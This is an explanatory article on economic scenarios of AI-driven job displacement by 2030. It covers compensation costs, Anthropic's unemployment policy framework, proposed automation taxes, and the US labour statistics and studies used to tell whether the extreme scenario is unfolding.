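The extreme scenario makes the country much richer, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers. Before AI, cognitive workers receive 62.4 percent of labor income, and labor income is 60 percent of GDP, so their pay is about 37 percent of GDP. By 2030, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI, a loss equal to 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP. GDP in the scenario is a third larger than no-AI GDP, so replacing the loss would take about 9 percent of it. Korinek and colleagues compare this to Social Security and Medicare combined, and note that no past transfer in response to technological change has been as large.

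The numbers are worse in the paper's mixed case. There, AI is only as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as completely as in the extreme scenario, and capital is hard to add. Apart from the two GDP gains, the 9 percent and the 84 percent, the figures below are calculations from the paper's results.

| | Extreme scenario | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP, against the no-AI path | 32.4% | 7.2% |
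| Cognitive workers' loss, as a share of no-AI GDP | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Transfer needed, as a share of actual GDP | about 9% | 5.6% |
| Share of the GDP gain that the transfer takes | 36% | 84% |
| Gain left for everyone else, as a share of no-AI GDP | 20.8% | 1.2% |

The transfer in the mixed case is smaller, but it would use up nearly all of the country's gain. Getting the winners to agree would be much harder, since almost none of the gain would be left for them.

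The 9 percent figure probably overstates what the original cognitive workers would need. It includes all the pay lost from cognitive occupations, but some of the people who used to earn that pay now work elsewhere at higher wages. Counting their new pay lowers the transfer to around 6 percent of GDP, or about 6.5 percent if they earn a quarter less than the going wage in their new occupations, as past displacement suggests they might. These are also rough calculations from the paper's results.

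According to Nolan, Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute has argued that rapid growth would bring in enough extra tax revenue to give policymakers room to help. Most of that revenue would have to come from taxes on capital income or consumption, because total labor income barely changes in the extreme scenario. Paying for the full 9 percent would take more than a third of the additional capital income, beyond what the government already collected from it.

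### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Three months before the scenarios came out, Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework*, which proposes US government responses to three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, which could include shares in AI companies | Wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retain workers, training grants, better job matching |
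| About 10% | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer automatically in every state | Help for hard-hit industries, payments for people whose benefits have run out, rules and incentives to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, moving toward the same basic amount for everyone | New taxes, public investment in work such as teaching and care, possibly a basic income or public stakes in AI companies |

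Whatever happens, Anthropic also wants better statistics on AI and jobs, a government unit to track AI's effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. Many states' systems were overwhelmed during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency benefit extensions.

The substantial scenario's 4.6 percent unemployment is a little below the lowest level in the plan, and the actual rate in November 2026 was 4 percent, according to KSBY's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent rate is closest to the middle level, and Gizmodo takes "unprecedented" to mean above the 25 percent of 1933. But the extreme scenario closely fits Anthropic's description of the highest level, in which output reaches a record while people search for work for more than two years. A government that watched only the unemployment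 rate could therefore respond too weakly. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labor force participation, underemployment and labor's share of income.

Unemployment insurance would have to last much longer than it does now. Regular benefits end after 26 weeks in most states. At the extreme scenario's job-finding rate of at most 3 percent a month, more than four fifths of displaced workers would still be out of work by then. Even with 99 weeks of benefits, the maximum after the financial crisis, about half would run out. (Both shares are calculations from the model's job-finding rate.)

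Wage insurance temporarily adds to the pay of displaced workers who accept a lower-paying job, so it could help a former office worker who is reluctant to become a care aide. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself, but acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Easier licensing could help people become electricians or nurses sooner. As Anthropic admits, investment accounts would do little for anyone displaced before 2030, because savings need time to grow.

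The most far-reaching proposal at the 10 percent level is to slow displacement itself. Anthropic would support regulations and incentives for this if they applied to every firm, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar conclusion, because in their model no voluntary agreement among firms would hold. In the extreme scenario, a slower pace would help a great deal, because spreading the required movement between occupations over several more years would let retirements and ordinary turnover replace some of the layoffs in the model.

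Anthropic based the plan's recommendations on AI systems that already existed in June 2026 or would arrive within about a year, and did not design the plan for the extreme scenario. It says it is not ready to advocate specific taxes or income programs for the highest level of unemployment.

### The $350 million pledge and outside proposals

Alongside the plan, Anthropic announced $350 million in funding: $200 million for policy research and $150 million for early-career fellowships. The sum is negligible next to the roughly $3.9 trillion a year that full compensation would cost in the extreme scenario, but it is not meant to pay compensation. Anthropic says in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) that it will mainly support projects costing $5 million to $30 million, so the $200 million could pay for about seven to 40 projects.

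Possible projects include guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed, unconditional incomes large enough to live on, and a comparison of taxes on AI's profits. Another project could be a "fire drill" that rapidly expands a promising program for job seekers across a state. This would be especially useful because a training program that works for a few thousand people may fail when millions need it. But slow trials would produce results too late to help in the extreme scenario. Anthropic has asked researchers to share findings at key points along the way.

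Gizmodo called the plan "a concept of a plan" and questioned how the federal government would respond. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published their study before the plan, but their results count against relying on several of its measures. In their model, neither a basic income nor a tax on capital income changes a firm's incentive to automate too much, and retraining and giving workers shares reduce the excess automation without eliminating it. They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose when the task is automated. The revenue could pay for retraining.

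Anthropic's list includes levies on AI use, but only as a possible source of revenue once unemployment is above historical peaks. A tax meant to prevent excessive layoffs would have to start earlier. If demand then held up and automation mainly made the country richer, the tax would slow a useful technology to solve a problem that hadn't occurred. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model makes this risk easy to overlook.

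Other initiatives focus more on research and representation than on direct help. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, urged policymakers to study AI's economic effects and create safeguards, Nolan reports. In August, lawmakers asked Warsh to include worker representatives on the Fed's new AI task force, in a letter posted by Senator Warnock's office (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names three task force leaders: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios. By November, the task force had not resolved who would gain from AI, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

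### A planning scenario or a thought experiment

The economists who considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment have good reasons. It combines very capable AI, fast adoption, no new tasks for people and an unusually slow job search, and it needs an unprecedented investment boom. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* describes it as a stress test in which several aggressive assumptions come true together.

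Other critics consider the scenarios too mild. Gizmodo mocked Anthropic for leaving out the possibility that AI kills everyone. Shortly before, some of the company's researchers had publicly put that risk above 10 percent within a decade. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the model's omissions.

McCrory defends the exercise as a basis for planning. "In some real sense, we have agency over which future is likely to materialize," he told Brown. The paper also calls preparing for possible disruption "the prudent course".

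A thought experiment can still be useful for planning. Bank regulators don't claim that a severe recession is likely when they test whether banks could survive one. States could likewise use the extreme scenario to check whether their unemployment systems could pay 20 million people for two years. Upgrading those systems would be worthwhile even in an ordinary recession. Large new taxes or limits on automation are harder to justify in advance, because their value depends on how likely mass displacement is, and the scenarios don't include probabilities.

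## Checking the scenario against labor market data

If the US economy were on the extreme path, unemployment would rise among people from cognitive occupations and fall among everyone else. That split would be the clearest sign, because an ordinary recession raises unemployment in both groups. Korinek and colleagues took nearly all their normal labor market values from official surveys, so anyone can follow the same measures as new data come out.

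| Measure | Normal value | Extreme scenario by 2030 | Official series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, cognitive occupations | 2.9% | Rises to 17.9% | Current Population Survey (CPS), Table A-13 |
| Unemployment rate, other occupations | 5.4% | Falls to about 4% | CPS, Table A-13 |
| Employed people who become unemployed each month | 0.84% in cognitive occupations, 1.84% in others | Roughly doubles in cognitive occupations | CPS, matched monthly records |
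| Unemployed people who find a job each month | 22% | Falls to about 3% for cognitive workers, rises for others | CPS, matched monthly records |
| Job-finders who change group | 14.3% overall, 19% of those from cognitive occupations | Rises to nearly all of those from cognitive occupations | CPS, matched monthly records |
| Openings outside cognitive work | Employers fill about 65% of all openings within a month | Openings multiply, and employers fill about 17% | Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey |
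| Pay in other occupations relative to cognitive ones | Grows at the same rate | Rises by about 50% | Employment Cost Index, by occupational group |

Apart from the 17.9 percent, the values for the extreme scenario are calculations from the paper's equations and results.

Table A-13 of the monthly jobs report has one category for management and professional jobs and another for sales and office jobs, which together make up the cognitive group. Measuring the monthly flows takes more work, because researchers have to match each person's survey answers across months. They should compare their results with the survey rates of 0.84 and 1.84 percent, not the model's 0.63 and 1.40 percent, because Korinek and colleagues lowered both survey rates to fit the 2025 unemployment rate while keeping the ratio between them.

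Job finding is a more sensitive measure than job loss. In the extreme scenario, a cognitive worker's monthly risk of losing a job only about doubles, while an unemployed cognitive worker's chance of finding one falls by almost 90 percent. The overall share of job-finders who change group is less useful because it rises only from 14 to about 20 percent, since by then most people finding jobs are experienced drivers, cooks and builders.

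The survey of job openings sorts them by industry, not occupation, so a hospital's openings include both nurses and cleaners. Construction, transportation and restaurants are the industries closest to the model's other occupations. The Employment Cost Index measures pay for a fixed mix of jobs, so it doesn't rise just because employers lay off their lowest-paid staff.

### The latest figures

In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, many of whom do cognitive work, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. The number of people jobless for less than five weeks, a rough guide to new job losses, fell by 623,000 over the year to 1.9 million.

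The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish totals for the model's two groups, so the next table adds up the occupational figures from its report for October 2026 and from *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026), which covers March.

| | March 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, cognitive occupations | 2.8% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
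| Unemployment rate, other occupations | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Cognitive occupations' share of employment | 62.7% | 63.0% | 63.3% |

Unemployment among cognitive workers is slightly below its normal level, and their share of employment has been rising, whereas the extreme scenario requires that share to fall sharply. The October figures look a little better than they would with seasonal adjustment, which raises the national rate for that month from 3.9 to 4.1 percent. They cannot be compared with figures for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the survey that month.

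Some occupations exposed to AI have done worse than average. Unemployment among computer and mathematical workers rose from 3.1 percent in March 2025 to 3.9 percent in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But among arts, design and media workers, who include writers and illustrators, it fell from 5.9 to 2.7 percent over the same year. Swings this large are common in small groups, so a single month's rate for one occupation is weak evidence either way.

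The industry data are also mixed. Employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, and the information industry lost jobs in August, September and October 2026. Professional and business services, which employ many lawyers, accountants and consultants, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026.

Long-term unemployment is another monthly check, because most displaced workers in the extreme scenario search for years. The share of unemployed people who had been looking for at least 27 weeks rose only slightly, from 27.3 percent in June to 28.0 percent in November.

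### What has happened to workers exposed to AI

Averages for 100 million cognitive workers could hide an effect on the most exposed occupations. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared workers in the most exposed quarter with workers whose jobs involve no observed AI use. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed workers since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

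The researchers did find that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations had slowed by 14 percent in relative terms, but the result is barely statistically significant. The slowdown may also reflect young people staying in their existing jobs or choosing other careers, or errors in how the survey recorded job changes. The first version of the paper had a chart with the labels for exposed and unexposed workers swapped, which Anthropic corrected three days later, TechInformed reports. The researchers intend to repeat the analysis and said they wanted a method in place "before meaningful effects have emerged", according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026).

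The strongest evidence of a problem for young workers comes from ADP payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after controlling for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

The three economists updated the study in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They report that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in other occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent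 in the rest.

This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The number who left or lost their jobs changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people with their work. This difference supports the scenarios' distinction between automating work and helping people do it.

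It is less certain how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results monthly. The lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. This is also a reason to be cautious about the US and UK studies that, according to SIEPR, found hiring of young exposed workers falling from 2022 onward.

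Even a large gap for young workers has little effect on total employment. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022. If all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would equal only 1.4 percent of all jobs in the sample, an upper limit calculated from the published shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job displacement across the economy.

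The findings of two September 2026 studies on new graduates seem to conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used Current Population Survey data for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure showed no significant increase either.

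The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), by contrast, reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points, and earnings by 13 percent, among new graduates from the fields most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, because a fall among the most exposed graduates might barely change the average for all graduates. Part of the fall in earnings also came from graduates who took jobs in lower-paying industries, and they don't count as unemployed.

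Results from France show how employers can change their hiring without cutting staff. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that reported heavy AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

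Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose work Korinek and colleagues cite, surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, and the survey answers were linked to official records of pay and hours. AI chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time on average but had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 2 percent. The study is a limited guide to the scenarios because workers in 2024 had chatbots, not the AI agents that now complete long tasks alone.

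A more recent analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The evidence on pay is less consistent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in occupations with heavy AI use, but there was no detectable effect on employment. If AI caused the slower wage growth, cognitive pay may be more flexible than the scenarios assume, which would mean fewer future layoffs. But the largest declines were among service workers, and AI does little of the work in most service jobs, so other causes probably played a part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little adjustment in base pay so far.

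In both the substantial and extreme scenarios, the model would at first produce slower hiring without more layoffs, because employers start by not replacing people who quit. The studies of young workers are therefore compatible with the early stages of a large shift, but equally compatible with a small shift that stops there. The age pattern doesn't help to choose between them because the model doesn't separate workers by age or experience.

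### Why calm data fit all three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues say the small effects so far could mean either that AI's influence on the labor market will stay modest or that a much larger change has only just begun. It is too early to tell from the data which is right, because all three scenarios start from the same figures in mid-2026 and diverge mainly after 2027.

In the second half of 2026, about 700,000 people would have to leave cognitive work in the extreme scenario, compared with a little over 200,000 in the substantial one. Survey error can hide a difference of that size, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in household survey employment as statistically significant only when it reaches about 650,000.

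The unemployment rate would not quickly show whether the extreme scenario was happening either. A rough solution of the model's equations gives an overall rate of about 5 percent at the start of 2028 in that scenario, a year before it reaches 8 to 9 percent. Five percent is only half a point above the actual rate in November 2025, and the rate then fell by that much within a year. Layoffs would come later still, because until around the middle of 2028 employers could make nearly all the required cuts by not replacing people who quit.

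Data on AI use could separate the scenarios sooner. At the start of 2028, AI does about 12 percent of cognitive work in the extreme scenario and about 6 percent in the substantial one. A survey that measured the share of tasks, and not just the share of firms using AI, could detect that difference before it had much effect on unemployment. (The figures for timing in this and the two preceding paragraphs are calculations from the paper's adoption curves and equations, apart from the official statistics.)

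Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which path the economy is on. That seems reasonable for AI use and hiring, but the path could take longer to show up in unemployment.

### What could mislead

A recession could look like the start of mass displacement, because employers would lay off office workers and job searches would lengthen. But in a recession, builders, restaurants and transport companies would also advertise fewer jobs, and unemployment would rise among their workers too. In the extreme scenario, these employers are desperate for staff and keep raising pay. The two would be harder to tell apart if AI-related layoffs reduced spending enough to cause a recession.

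High interest rates probably explain some of the slower hiring. Companies that rely on loans or investors, including many software companies, tend to hire less when rates are high. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the latest slowdown with high interest rates and inflation. Forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month.

Interest rates don't seem to explain the whole gap for young workers, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after accounting for how strongly higher rates affected different jobs, and after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

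A hiring freeze can hurt new graduates without raising the unemployment rate for cognitive workers. Table A-13 classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked appears only in the national total, and one who waited tables during college counts as an unemployed service worker. Data on young people and first-time job seekers are therefore also useful for detecting AI's effects.

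Those figures have not clearly worsened so far. In October 2026, 778,000 unemployed people were looking for their first job, almost the same number as in June. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 rose from 7.1 percent in August to 8.0 percent in September, then fell to 7.5 percent in October.

Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by about 1 million in the year to November 2026. The number of employed people also fell slightly, by 123,000, so the lower unemployment rate does not mean that more people found work. Economists disagreed about the November report. One economist Rainey quotes thought the economy was at or close to full employment, with few people left to hire.

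There is little sign that displaced office workers are giving up on finding work. Labor force participation fell over the year but has barely changed since January. The Bureau updates its population estimates each January, which can affect comparisons with the year before. In November, the number of people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed fell by 547,000 to 5.5 million. Only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

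On its own, a fall in cognitive workers' real pay would be weak evidence of an effect of AI, because inflation has reduced real pay for workers in general. Average hourly pay rose 3.0 percent in the year to November, while prices rose about 3.7 percent. The extreme scenario requires cognitive workers' pay to fall behind that of builders, drivers and cooks, by a margin that grows each year.
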